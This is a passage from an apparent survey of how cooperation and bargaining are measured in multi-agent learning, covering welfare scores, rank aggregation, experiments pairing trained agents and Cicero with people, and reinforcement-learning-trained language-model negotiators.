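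The average number of rounds to agreement also depends on whether failed negotiations are included. If an agent agrees in round 2 half the time and otherwise reaches a ten-round limit, its average is 2 rounds over completed deals and 6 over all negotiations. Whether speed matters depends on the game. When the pie shrinks by a tenth each round, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first. Deal or No Deal does not shrink the pie over time, so a quick agreement may just mean that one side did not bargain.

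The Nash product is meaningful only when both players gain. Two losses multiply to a positive number, so a deal that leaves the players 2 and 3 points worse off than no deal scores 6. Researchers must also choose whether to multiply the payoffs within each deal and then average the products, or average each player's payoffs and then multiply. Li and colleagues' scores match the product of average payoffs. For example, the agent whose partners averaged 7.39 earned 5.98 itself, and the product is about 44, the score they report. Under this method, two agents that alternate between (10, 0) and (0, 10) score 25, although the product for each deal is zero.

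Average shares can mislead in the same way. When Cao and colleagues' selfish agents exchanged symbols, one agent took everything in each game and chance decided which one, so each agent's average share would be about half. A plot of the individual deals would show the all-or-nothing splits.

### Counting what the agents do

Researchers measure cooperation by counting particular actions or their direct effects, because an agent's return does not show whether it cooperated. In Clean Up, the agent that stays in the orchard while others clean the river can easily have the highest return. A low return could come from selfishness or from lack of skill. Guo, Shi and colleagues count cleaned river tiles in Clean Up, apples left on the map in Commons Harvest and coins of an agent's own colour in the Coin Game.

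Comparing a count with a return can separate motive from skill. Coin Game agents that learned from their own rewards each picked up about 101 coins of their own colour and had a return of 39. Agents trained on a shared reward picked up 164 such coins and had a return of 164. The count alone could suggest that the first group was worse at finding coins.

The returns suggest that the selfish agents were as good at collecting coins as the cooperative agents, but lost points by taking their partner's coins. A taken coin earns the taker 1 point and takes 2 from its owner, so when both players behave alike, an agent's return is the number of its own coins it collects minus the number it takes from its partner. Selfish agents with 101 own-colour coins and a return of 39 must therefore have taken about 62 of their partner's coins. Their total of about 163 coins is almost exactly what the cooperative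 agents collected.

Counts can also be misleading. In Commons Harvest, a higher count of apples left on the map means waste beyond a certain point. In all three versions of the game, agents with a social value orientation of 90°, whose own reward carried a penalty unless the others earned far more, left 29% to 59% more apples than agents trained on a shared reward. They also had lower returns, 255 compared with 420 in the open version, because they left apples that the group could safely have eaten.

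Researchers must also decide in advance which action counts as cooperative. Cleaning a river tile is a reasonable choice in Clean Up, but a group needs only a limited amount of cleaning, and the group's total does not show whether one agent did all of it. Researchers cannot average the counts across games, because a river tile and a coin have no common unit.

### Scoring different games on one scale

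To compare games, researchers have to rescale the payoffs. Stastny and colleagues wanted to compare cooperation in social dilemmas with cooperation in bargaining problems, without deciding which welfare function was correct. For a pair of policies π, they computed

score(π) = max over w in W of [w(π) − w(π_d)] / [w* − w(π_d)]

where W is a set of welfare functions, π_d is the outcome when cooperation fails and w* is the highest value of w that any pair of policies can reach. Each welfare function thus gives 0 for failure and 1 for its own ideal outcome, and the pair gets the best of these results.

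In their experiments with the asymmetric concert game, W contained the sum of the payoffs and the sum minus a penalty for inequality. The calculation is easier to follow if we replace the second function with the smaller of the two payoffs:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Scaled sum | Scaled smaller payoff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to Bach | (4, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both go to Stravinsky | (2, 2) | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
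| Coin toss between the two | (3, 1.5) | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Different concerts | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score works as designed, giving full marks to pairs that settle on either concert and none to pairs that miss each other. But it gives (4, 1) and (2, 2) the same value, so it cannot show who gained from an agreement.

The score also depends on which welfare functions are in the set. The coin toss scores only 0.9 here, but it would score 1 if the set included the Nash product, because it has the highest Nash product. Adding a function can raise a score but never lower it, because the formula takes the maximum. A researcher who uses more welfare functions in one game than in another can therefore make cooperation look easier in the game with more functions.

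The choice of failure point also affects the score. For the bargaining Coin Game, Stastny and colleagues used (0, 0), the result when both agents punish each other so thoroughly that neither collects any coins. Suppose the best possible total is 10 and a pair reaches 8. Its score on the sum is 0.8 if the failure total is 0, but 4/6, or 0.67, if failure means that each agent collects its own coins for a total of 4.

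### Scaling by the best and worst entrants

Many games have no known ideal outcome. A common alternative is to scale each method's score s by the best and worst scores in the experiment:

n = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

*Min-max scaling* subtracts the lowest score in the comparison from a method's score, then divides by the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Its flaw is that a method's result depends on which other methods are included. If three methods score 1, 2 and 3, the middle one gets (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. Adding a fourth method that scores −1 raises that result to (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75, even though the method's own score is still 2.

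*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* uses this scaling to combine its five tournaments, and its Coin Game results show the flaw. The learning rule DUOS averaged 0.048 points per step, which scales to 0.68 because Reciprocator came last with −0.559. With the same payoffs but Reciprocator left out of the scaling, DUOS gets 0.54. Lee and colleagues warn that Reciprocator needs more episodes than their Coin Game allowed, so including a rival tested under unsuitable conditions raised DUOS's score in this game by 0.14. DUOS would still have had the highest average over all five games without this increase.

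Min-max scaling also stretches small differences. In Chicken, the best and worst methods differed by only 0.22 points per round, compared with 0.91 in Stag Hunt. A lead of 0.1 points therefore becomes about 0.45 on the common scale in Chicken and 0.11 in Stag Hunt.

This stretching helps to explain why the naive learner's scaled score in the Chicken tournament rose from 0.20 to 0.87 when SHAPER joined the field, even though the learner's average reward fell from 1.64 to 1.53. SHAPER was neither the best nor the worst entrant, so it did not set either end of the scale. But it reduced the other methods' rewards by different amounts, and the scaling magnified these small changes.

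### Ranks and game-theoretic ratings

*Rank aggregation* avoids the problem of units by using only the order of the methods in each game. The simplest version adds up each method's ranks, and the lowest total wins. Four methods took part in all five of Lee and colleagues' tournaments. Ranking these four by their published scores gives:

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Sum of ranks | Average scaled score |
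|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0.71 |
| DUOS | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 0.82 |
| M-FOS | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 0.61 |
| Naive learner | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 0.39 |

DUOS has the highest average scaled score, but SHAPER has the best ranks. SHAPER finished ahead of DUOS in three of the five games and ahead of each of the other two methods in four, so it would win a majority vote in which each game counted as one vote. The claim that DUOS came first overall therefore depends on how one combines the results from the games.

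Neither scaled scores nor ranks are clearly the right way to combine results across games. Scaling can exaggerate small differences. SHAPER's scaled score in Chicken was only 0.03, which pulled down its average, even though DUOS led there by just 0.17 points per round. Ranks count a tiny lead as much as a huge one. Majority votes can also produce cycles. If three methods rank ABC, BCA and CAB in three games, then A beats B in two games, B beats C in two and C beats A in two.

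*Game-theoretic ratings* treat the table of payoffs between methods as a game in which each player chooses a method to enter. They rate each method by its payoff against an equilibrium mixture of methods in this game, rather than weighting all opponents equally. Adding copies of a weak method therefore does not inflate the ratings of the methods that beat it, because the equilibrium depends on which behaviours are available, not on how many entrants share them.

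In Chicken, players get 3 each if both swerve and 0 each if both go straight. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and its opponent gets 4. In a tournament with nine swerving programs and one that goes straight, the straight program averages 4 and the others 2.78. With one swerving program and nine straight ones, the swerving program averages 1 and the others 0.44, so the rarer type wins in both tournaments.

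At the symmetric equilibrium, half the players choose each program and both programs earn 2, so they get the same rating however many copies enter. But Chicken has two other equilibria, in which one player always goes straight and earns 4 while the other always swerves and earns 1. A rating based on one of these would favour going straight. The person rating the programs therefore has to choose between equilibria, the same problem that makes bargaining hard for the agents.

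Tewolde and colleagues' evolutionary test of language models uses a related idea, because a model's success comes to depend on how well it does against other successful models. If there are several stable populations, the result can depend on each model's starting share of the population.

### Which numbers to publish

A critic can object that every aggregate measure implies a view of fairness, and that calling the result "overall performance" hides this. Adding up returns treats a point as equally valuable to every agent, while reporting only the worst-off agent's return leaves out gains to everyone else. Averaging scaled scores gives each game the same weight, even if one has much lower stakes.

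Researchers usually address the limits of any single measure by reporting several together. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), for example, plots the surplus from a shared pool alongside the Gini coefficient, the number of active players and when the pool ran out. This makes it easier to notice when a large surplus goes to only a few players. It does not settle which group did best when the measures rank the groups differently, and a long list makes it easy to emphasise whichever result looks good. Naming the main measure before the experiment reduces that temptation.

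Researchers should also publish the raw payoffs of every pairing, for both players. Lee and colleagues did this, so anyone can check how DUOS ranks under a different rule or without a particular opponent. Bargaining studies also need to report individual outcomes, because a table of averages cannot distinguish a pair that always splits equally from one that takes turns winning everything.

If a measure has already shaped the agents, reporting additional measures afterwards cannot correct for its influence. In Gallego's Clean Up experiments, the coding agent added an explicit fairness mechanism in all four runs that selected for the worst-off player's return, and in none of the four runs that selected for efficiency.

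## Experiments with human partners

People are the hardest held-out co-players to prepare for. They differ from one another, change their approach during a session and bring ideas about fairness from outside the game. For instance, many people reject a very low ultimatum offer, even though accepting it would earn them more. Games with people are also scarce, whereas researchers can run a test bot as often as they like. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues trained each best response over 10,000 games of Deal or No Deal, while their whole test of agents with people produced 547 games.

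Unfamiliar behaviour is a particular problem for agents that try to identify their opponent, because a person may not resemble any of the opponents they trained against. Four of the five agents in that test used the moves so far to estimate which training opponent they were facing, and planned accordingly.

### How the study worked

Li and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to negotiate either with agents or with each other. After a tutorial, participants had to correctly answer four questions about the rules. The 71.4% who passed went on to play, and the others were paid for their time. This kind of test excludes people who have misread the rules, but it also means the results come from fairly attentive players.

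Participants earned $2.50 plus $0.10 per point, with an average bonus of $3.70 for about 18 minutes. The stakes were real but small, since an extra 2 points in a game were worth 20 cents. *PieArena* (2026), a study in which business students negotiated, cites a 1999 review of 74 experiments that found no substantial differences in average bargaining behaviour between zero, low and high incentives. Small payments may therefore affect bargaining less than one would expect.

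Each participant in the agent condition played all five agents once, in random order, with the first mover chosen at random. All the agents therefore played the same people, and no agent always benefited from their practice or suffered from their fatigue. In the human condition, groups of six played a round robin. Every game had a 120-second limit so that one unresponsive person could not delay the others. On screen, each partner was labeled "the other player", and agents waited about 10 seconds on average before each move.

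### Choosing five agents out of 113

Each person could play only five games, so Li and colleagues had to choose among the agents they had trained. They had 113 agents play each other and found the most competitive ones with game-theoretic ratings, which score each agent against an equilibrium mixture of agents. To find the most cooperative agent, they replaced the payoffs with each pair's total or Nash product. To find the fairest, they used the negative of the absolute difference between the two payoffs. The fifth agent was a deep Q-network (DQN) trained in self-play without search.

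The labels therefore describe how the agents performed against other agents, not necessarily what they were built to pursue. One of the two "competitive" agents, for example, used a search that penalised unequal payoffs.

The table gives average points per game, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column shows what each agent earned against a copy of itself.

| Partner | People earned | Average of both | Agent earned | Agent in self-play |
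|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play DQN | 5.86 [5.37, 6.40] | 6.18 [5.82, 6.56] | 6.50 [5.93, 7.06] | 4.85 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 [4.56, 5.63] | 5.30 [4.93, 5.76] | 5.49 [4.87, 6.11] | 4.97 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 [5.49, 6.55] | 5.76 [5.33, 6.12] | 5.54 [4.96, 6.10] | 5.04 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 [6.23, 7.20] | 6.44 [6.11, 6.75] | 6.17 [5.66, 6.64] | 6.67 |
| Fair | 7.39 [6.89, 7.87] | 6.69 [6.34, 7.01] | 5.98 [5.44, 6.49] | 6.52 |
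| Another person | 6.93 [6.72, 7.14] | 6.93 [6.72, 7.14] | – | – |

People reached a deal in 482 of 483 games with each other (99.8%). The 129 people who played agents reached one in 526 of 547 games (96.2%). The DQN took the most for itself, and only the fair agent reached a joint result that Li and colleagues consider comparable to that of two people.

Self-play scores did not predict these results well. The DQN scored lowest of the five agents when paired with a copy of itself but had the third-highest joint result with people. The cooperative agent was best in self-play and did slightly worse with people. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because it had overfitted to conventions that agents share. They also suggest that the fair agent adapted well because its training mixture gave weight to many different policies.

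The fair agent had been selected for small differences in payoff against other agents, but its results with people were less equal. People earned an average of 1.41 points more than it did, the largest gap in the table.

### What the intervals support

A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true average in about 95% of repeated studies. The agents differed most clearly in how much their human partners earned. The interval for people facing the fair agent lies entirely above the intervals for people facing the DQN agent or either competitive agent, so the choice of agent affected people's earnings.

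The agents' own earnings are much less certain. All five intervals include the values from 5.93 to 6.10, and the DQN's lead of 0.52 points over the fair agent could easily be due to chance. Each agent played only about 109 games. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a paper on a competition in which 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations with AI agents, estimates that a reliable ranking needs at least 100 negotiations per agent, but the number needed depends on how much results vary and how close the agents' results are.

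The claim that the fair agent matched human pairs is also uncertain. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts human pairs 0.24 points ahead of it, with a range from 0.16 behind to 0.64 ahead, so the agent may have matched them or fallen noticeably short. The same calculation puts human pairs 0.49 points ahead of the cooperative agent, with a range from about 0.1 to 0.9. But the fair agent's 0.25-point lead over the cooperative agent could be due to chance.

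A more serious complication is that the figures exclude games that ran out of time. The 129 participants should have played 645 games with agents, but 98 of these (15.2%) timed out, compared with 6.3% of the games between people. Counting timeouts as failures lowers the deal rate to about 82% with agents and 93% between people. If the timeouts were spread evenly over the five agents and scored zero, the fair agent's joint result would fall from 6.69 to about 5.7 and that of human pairs from 6.93 to about 6.5, so the fair agent would no longer match human pairs. The comparison depends on how many timeouts occurred in the fair agent's games, so studies with a time limit should report timeouts separately for each agent.

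Li and colleagues' selection of agents also limits the conclusion. They chose all five without using results from people, so they couldn't pick a winner after the fact. But the agent that people would have done best with may be among the 108 that were not tested with people. Only one or two agents represent each label. The study shows that this particular fair agent did well with people, but it can't establish that selecting or training for fairness generally produces agents that do.

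### Cicero wins but persuades less

Players in Deal or No Deal can only exchange offers, whereas the seven players in the board game Diplomacy compete for territory, negotiate in private and are free to break their promises. Meta's 2022 Diplomacy agent, Cicero, combines a language model that writes messages with a strategic model that chooses moves. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. This result does not show how much of Cicero's success came from negotiating.

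In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games of Diplomacy between people and the AI agent Cicero. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours and told them that a computer was playing. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the remaining places. Before each round of talks, people entered the moves they were planning. The researchers could compare these plans with the final moves and count how often somebody had adopted a suggestion that was not in their plan.

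Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it also held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. Its messages were less effective than its moves:

| Messages sent to people | From people | From Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Messages the recipient took for a lie | 7.1% | 14.4% |
| Messages followed by a broken commitment | 1.5% | 0.8% |

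People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although it seems to have broken fewer commitments than they did. The comparison of broken commitments is uncertain because only about half of those flagged by the researchers' software were real. People also reported lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to each other.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero relies on strategy more than on communication. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, changing how they communicated had little effect on how much territory they gained. But Cicero's low persuasion rate with people could also have arisen because players, who knew that a bot was present, discounted messages they thought came from it.

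By the end of the game, the human players identified Cicero with an F-score of 0.81, but this does not clearly show that they could tell it from a person. The F-score combines the share of accusations that were correct and the share of bots that were found. About two thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero, so labelling every opponent a bot would have scored about 0.8.

### Agents that manage a shared resource

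A trained agent can also take part as a manager with no stake of its own. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave an agent control of a pool of 200 units shared by four people. In each round, the manager allocates units to the players, and each player chooses how many to return and keeps the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200. If the manager hands out the full pool, players can sustain it by returning 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what they receive.

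The manager's rule determines whether returning anything is worthwhile. Under equal allocation, a player who returns 1 unit adds 1.4 to the pool but gets only a quarter of that, 0.35, in the next round. Allocating in proportion to what players returned in the previous round rewards contributors, but anyone who returns nothing once receives nothing from then on.

To make up for the shortage of human partners, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to copy how people had behaved in several hundred earlier games. They then trained the manager on these virtual players to maximise the total that players kept. In the first experiment, 640 new participants played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four managers. The trained manager produced about two and a half times the surplus of the best fixed rule, proportional allocation. The Gini coefficient was just over 0.2 under the trained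 manager and just under 0.4 under proportional allocation. When players returned too little, the trained manager typically excluded them for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer.

The researchers then wrote a simple rule to imitate this behaviour. It mixes equal and proportional allocation, giving equal allocation a weight of (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool. The weight is 1 when the pool is full, 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180, so players who have returned little get a substantial share only when the pool is nearly full. In a second experiment this rule did about as well as the trained manager and produced more equal results. A retrained manager later earned a higher surplus than the rule, but players preferred the rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand.

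This preference may partly reflect the instructions. Players under the simple rule read an explanation of how it worked, while players under the trained manager read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Giving both groups the same amount of explanation would help separate the effect of the policy from the effect of understanding it.

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, used an agent that recommended which members of a group should be connected. Groups finished with 77.7% cooperation under this agent and 42.8% when the connections stayed fixed. The two conditions had 208 and 176 participants respectively, but people in a group influence one another, so the comparison is effectively between 13 groups and 11.

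Both studies show that agents trained in simulation can change how people behave. They are weak evidence about bargaining agents, because a manager whose objective is the group's success never has to claim a share for itself.

### What participants think they are facing

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested how much a partner's label affects bargaining. Groups of three divided 12 points over ten rounds, and any two players could agree on a split. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human. The analysis covered 2,234 participants.

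In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than players labelled human (£0.73 compared with £0.88). When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they initially offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Most of the gap in earnings arose because players labelled AI got worse terms, and the rest because they were left out of deals more often. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting on a person's behalf.

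If a penalty of this size applied in Deal or No Deal, an agent that earns 6 points would lose about 1.1. That is slightly more than the difference between the highest- and lowest-earning agents in Li and colleagues' study, whose participants may have thought "the other player" was a person. Two studies of the same agent could therefore reach different results only because one told participants that they were playing an artificial agent. Researchers could measure this effect by labelling both human partners and trained agents as human in some games and as artificial in others. Two of these four conditions would mislabel the partner, so participants would need a full explanation afterwards, as Godazgar and colleagues gave theirs.

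Some studies avoid the problem by keeping people and machines apart. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment in which 216 people traded chips in groups of three, and language models then played among themselves from the same starting positions. This allows a direct comparison of how well people and models bargain, but it doesn't show how they would treat each other.

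### Few games and agents that do not learn

In Li and colleagues' experiment, each participant met each agent once, for at most two minutes. The agents could revise their beliefs during a negotiation, but they learned nothing from one game to the next. Participants could not learn whether an agent always gives in eventually, and they had no reason to reject a poor deal to get a better one from the same agent later. The results describe only first encounters, so an agent that did well could still do badly with people who have negotiated with it before.

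An agent can also perform better as people gain experience with it. Koster and colleagues had 80 groups play three games in a row, under either the retrained manager or proportional allocation. The surplus grew from the first game to the third under the retrained manager and shrank under proportional allocation. In a bargaining game, where the agent and the person compete for the same points, the person's experience could help or hurt the agent.

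Longer studies need not be expensive. Li and colleagues paid each participant about $6.20 for five games, so at the same rate, 50 games with each of 129 people would cost about $8,000. Keeping participants until the end is harder. Of the 3,249 people who joined a group in Godazgar and colleagues' ten-round experiment, 2,234 remained in the analysis, and some dropouts left because another member of their group had. If people are more likely to quit when they face a tough agent, the games left in the data will make that agent look easier to deal with than it is.

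## Language models trained to negotiate

Most of the trained agents described so far began by acting at random and had to learn everything, including that a partner can refuse an offer. A language model has already learned conventions from human text, so it can haggle, apologise and claim that a price is final. Its offers come as text, so researchers need a way to tell a binding offer from mere talk. It also gets the rules of the game from written instructions, called the *prompt*, so their wording is part of the experimental design, along with the payoffs.

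Many studies only prompt existing models, as Tewolde and colleagues did when they compared institutions in CoopEval. These studies show how a model behaves under particular instructions. To find out what an agent learns from bargaining, researchers have to update the model's weights with reinforcement learning.

### One training loop

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer to haggle over products from a collection of Amazon prices. The buyer was Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the seller was an untrained copy of the same model. The buyer had a private budget B and the seller a private cost C. Each training iteration had four steps:

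1. *Sample negotiations.* The buyer negotiates eight times over each of 64 products, for 512 negotiations of at most six rounds. Every message contains private reasoning, which the other side never sees, some talk, and a formal action such as an offer to buy at $35.
2. *Check the actions by rule.* A program reads the formal actions. It ends the negotiation if the buyer breaks the format or offers more than its budget, and it blocks any seller move that would accept less than the cost.
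3. *Compute the reward.* A deal at price P earns the buyer (B − P)/|B − C|, kept between −1 and 1. No deal earns 0, and breaking the format or the budget earns −1.
4. *Update the weights.* The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the average for the eight negotiations over the same product. It makes the buyer's messages more likely if the reward was above average and less likely if it was below.

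One of the products was a cologne with a list price of $70, a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24. Buying it for $30 gives a reward of 26/32.76, or 0.79, and buying it for $56 gives zero. Suppose four of the eight negotiations end at $30, two at $50 and two without a deal. The average reward is 0.44. A $50 deal gives a below-average reward of 0.18, so the update makes the messages that led to it less likely, even though the buyer gained from the deal.

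For some products, the budget is below the cost. Any deal then gives the buyer a negative reward, so its best option is to walk away.

Because the seller never learns, training the buyer is an ordinary single-agent problem, like training a best response in PSRO. The buyer's reward also does not include the seller's profit. The experiment therefore tests how well a model can learn to claim value from a fixed partner, not whether two learners find terms that suit both.

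### From early concessions to hard bargaining

Before training, the buyer tended to open close to its budget. It offered $50 for the cologne, and when the seller asked for $60, it went straight to its limit of $56. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, told the seller it could go no higher, and got the cologne at that price.

The buyer improved unevenly. Its opening offers fell sharply over the first 12 iterations, and between iterations 12 and 20 they were so low that the seller often walked away. The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly and reached more deals. After iteration 30 it lowered them again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

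Liu and colleagues attribute this last phase to persuasion, since the conversations became longer and the buyer seemed to be talking the seller down. But their experiment does not separate the effect of the buyer's arguments from the effect of its offers. The buyer may simply have learned how slowly it could raise its offers before this particular seller gave up. Sending the same sequence of offers with neutral messages would show how much the arguments contribute.

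### How the buyer did with new sellers

The researchers tested the buyer on 128 products it had not trained on, first with the seller from training and then with others. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the seller in one test. In three more, they prompted the seller to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost everything. The table shows the buyer's share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost in completed deals, where 0 means the buyer paid its whole budget and 1 means it paid only the seller's cost.

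| Seller | Untrained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer | Trained buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Begging | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Insulting | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Unyielding | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The trained buyer got the largest share from every seller, so its skill carried over. The hostile GPT-5.4 sellers are the most informative test because they differ from the training seller only in their instructions. Against them, the buyer's share fell by half and its deal rate dropped from 92% to 75%.

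The paper also reports an average reward of 0.408 for the trained buyer against the GPT-5.4 seller, the same as the buyer's share in completed deals. These two figures can't both be right if a quarter of the negotiations failed and earned nothing. Multiplying the share by the deal rate gives about 0.31, which is still well above the 0.17 that the same calculation gives for GPT-5.4 as buyer.

When the buyer's budget exceeds the seller's cost, every deal creates the same total gain and the price only divides it. With this gain scaled to 1, the trained buyer averages 0.31 and the GPT-5.4 seller 0.44, for a total of 0.75. With GPT-5.4 on both sides, the buyer averages 0.17 and the seller 0.75, for a total of about 0.91. The trained buyer earns more than the GPT-5.4 buyer, but it and the seller miss more deals that would have benefited both. Training still improved both the buyer's gain and the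 combined gain, since the untrained buyer reached a deal with this seller only 60.5% of the time.

### Several buyers and several products

A negotiator with more than one possible partner also has to decide whom to spend time on. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a seller one product and several simulated buyers with different private budgets. The seller talked to each buyer separately and had too few messages to finish every conversation.

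A seller whose product costs $30 might receive opening bids of $45 and $40 from buyers with budgets of $50 and $90, respectively. The lower bidder is then worth up to $60 in profit and the higher bidder at most $20. Liu and colleagues found that existing models tended to focus on the highest early bid. They then trained a seller with a reward based on its profit. This seller learned to test more buyers before settling on one, and it captured substantially more surplus than leading general-purpose models. The researchers report that this advantage carried over to buyers with unfamiliar negotiating styles and to new distributions of budgets.

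*Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), by much the same group, adds a choice between products. The seller offers several similar items, and each buyer takes at most one. A profitable early sale can then be a mistake. Suppose Ann values item A at $100 and item B at $90, while Ben values them at $95 and $40. Selling A to Ann, who values it most, leaves B for Ben and brings in at most $140. Selling A to Ben and B to Ann could bring in up to $185.

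The reward depended only on the seller's total surplus, yet the seller also became better at matching items to buyers. The seller equalled or beat trillion-parameter models on both surplus and matching. Liu and colleagues also tested it in larger and less balanced markets, with new price ranges and with buyers whose valuations were correlated. The gains carried over, but these tests changed the market and not how the buyers negotiate, so they are stronger evidence that the gains extend to new markets than to buyers who negotiate differently.

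### When a judge replaces the rule

A compromise between values is harder to check with a rule than a price is. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 1,100 moral and practical dilemmas, with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. Two copies of Qwen took on personas with opposing goals, such as minimising cost and maximising quality. Only one copy learned from each negotiation, while the other stayed frozen at the current stage of training.

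The copies had up to seven turns to agree on a concrete plan. If the judge decided that they had agreed, it scored a summary of the plan from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Failing to agree earned 0. The update trained the model on the negotiation messages, not the summary, so it could not improve its score just by learning to write better summaries.

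The researchers tested the trained model on 100 new dilemmas, each with a new pair of personas. GPT-5.2 compared its answers with those of other models in both orders, and a win counted only if the verdict was the same both times. The trained model did about as well on Collective Agency as a model trained for the same goal without negotiation, and it was substantially better at resolving conflicts. The gains carried over to new disputes and new stated goals, but the test provides little evidence about whether they would hold with partners trained in other ways.

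This experiment contains less conflict than the personas suggest. Both copies were told to raise the Collective Agency score as well as pursue their own objective, and were rewarded for the joint result, so they are more like the prosocial negotiators of Cao and colleagues than like a buyer and a seller. The personas had no separate payoffs, so the score cannot show whether one side gave in. Scoring each plan once from each persona's point of view would help detect this.

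### Shaping another model's learning

In the studies above, the partner is fixed while the agent learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) let both agents learn in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, to test whether one language model could steer the other's training. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, in repeated matrix games. The agents could not talk, and each move was a single symbol, such as C or D.

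One model was a naive learner that observed the previous round and updated its weights after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the *shaper*, updated only after five games. Its prompt also contained a running count of each outcome, such as one round of mutual cooperation and three of mutual defection. The shaper could therefore observe the effects of its co-player's learning, and its longer horizon meant it was rewarded for influencing that learning. The method, ShapeLLM, adapts ideas from M-FOS and SHAPER to models that keep their memory in the prompt.

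The table shows average points per round after training:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, changed reward | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In Chicken, each pair of naive learners settled on one player swerving and the other going straight, with chance deciding who swerved. The shaper got its co-player to swerve. In Stag Hunt, it led both players to the better equilibrium, which 90% of the naive pairs had missed. In the last row, the shaper taught a selfish partner to cooperate, but this depended on the researchers changing the shaper's goal by adding a reward for mutual cooperation.

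In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first reduced its cooperation, then held it at a level that kept its co-player cooperating, and finally cut it to almost nothing. The co-player ended up earning 0.10 points per round, although defecting every time would have guaranteed it at least 1. This shows that one learner can strongly mislead another, but also that this naive learner was weak. It may have stopped trying to defect and so never learned that defecting would earn it more. Freezing the shaper and training the co-player further, with more exploration, would show how long the exploitation lasts.

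Garcia Segura and colleagues confirmed that extra information about past rounds did not produce the effect without the shaper's training. They also varied the co-player's initial tendency to cooperate from about 25% to 75%, and the shaper still earned at least 3.95. However, they trained a new shaper for each kind of co-player, so the results show that the method works with several kinds, but not whether a trained shaper could exploit a co-player it had not trained with.

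### How much the wording matters

A small change to the prompt can change the result even when the game and the model stay the same. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, without training the models. They gave GPT-5.2 the same persona, a strategic player that maximises its own payoff, as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each condition 30 times.

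When two copies played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet points than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2, so testing only DeepSeek would have missed the effect.

GPT-5.2 also played against a program that always cooperates, against which cooperating earns 3 points per round and defecting earns 5. It earned 2.00 points more per round with the table format than with the paragraph format. This is the largest difference possible, so the model must have defected almost every time with the table and cooperated almost every time with the paragraph.

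Part of such a gap could come from the software, which recorded a defection whenever it could not read a reply after one retry. A format that causes more unreadable replies would therefore look less cooperative, so studies of this kind should report the number of such replies for each condition.

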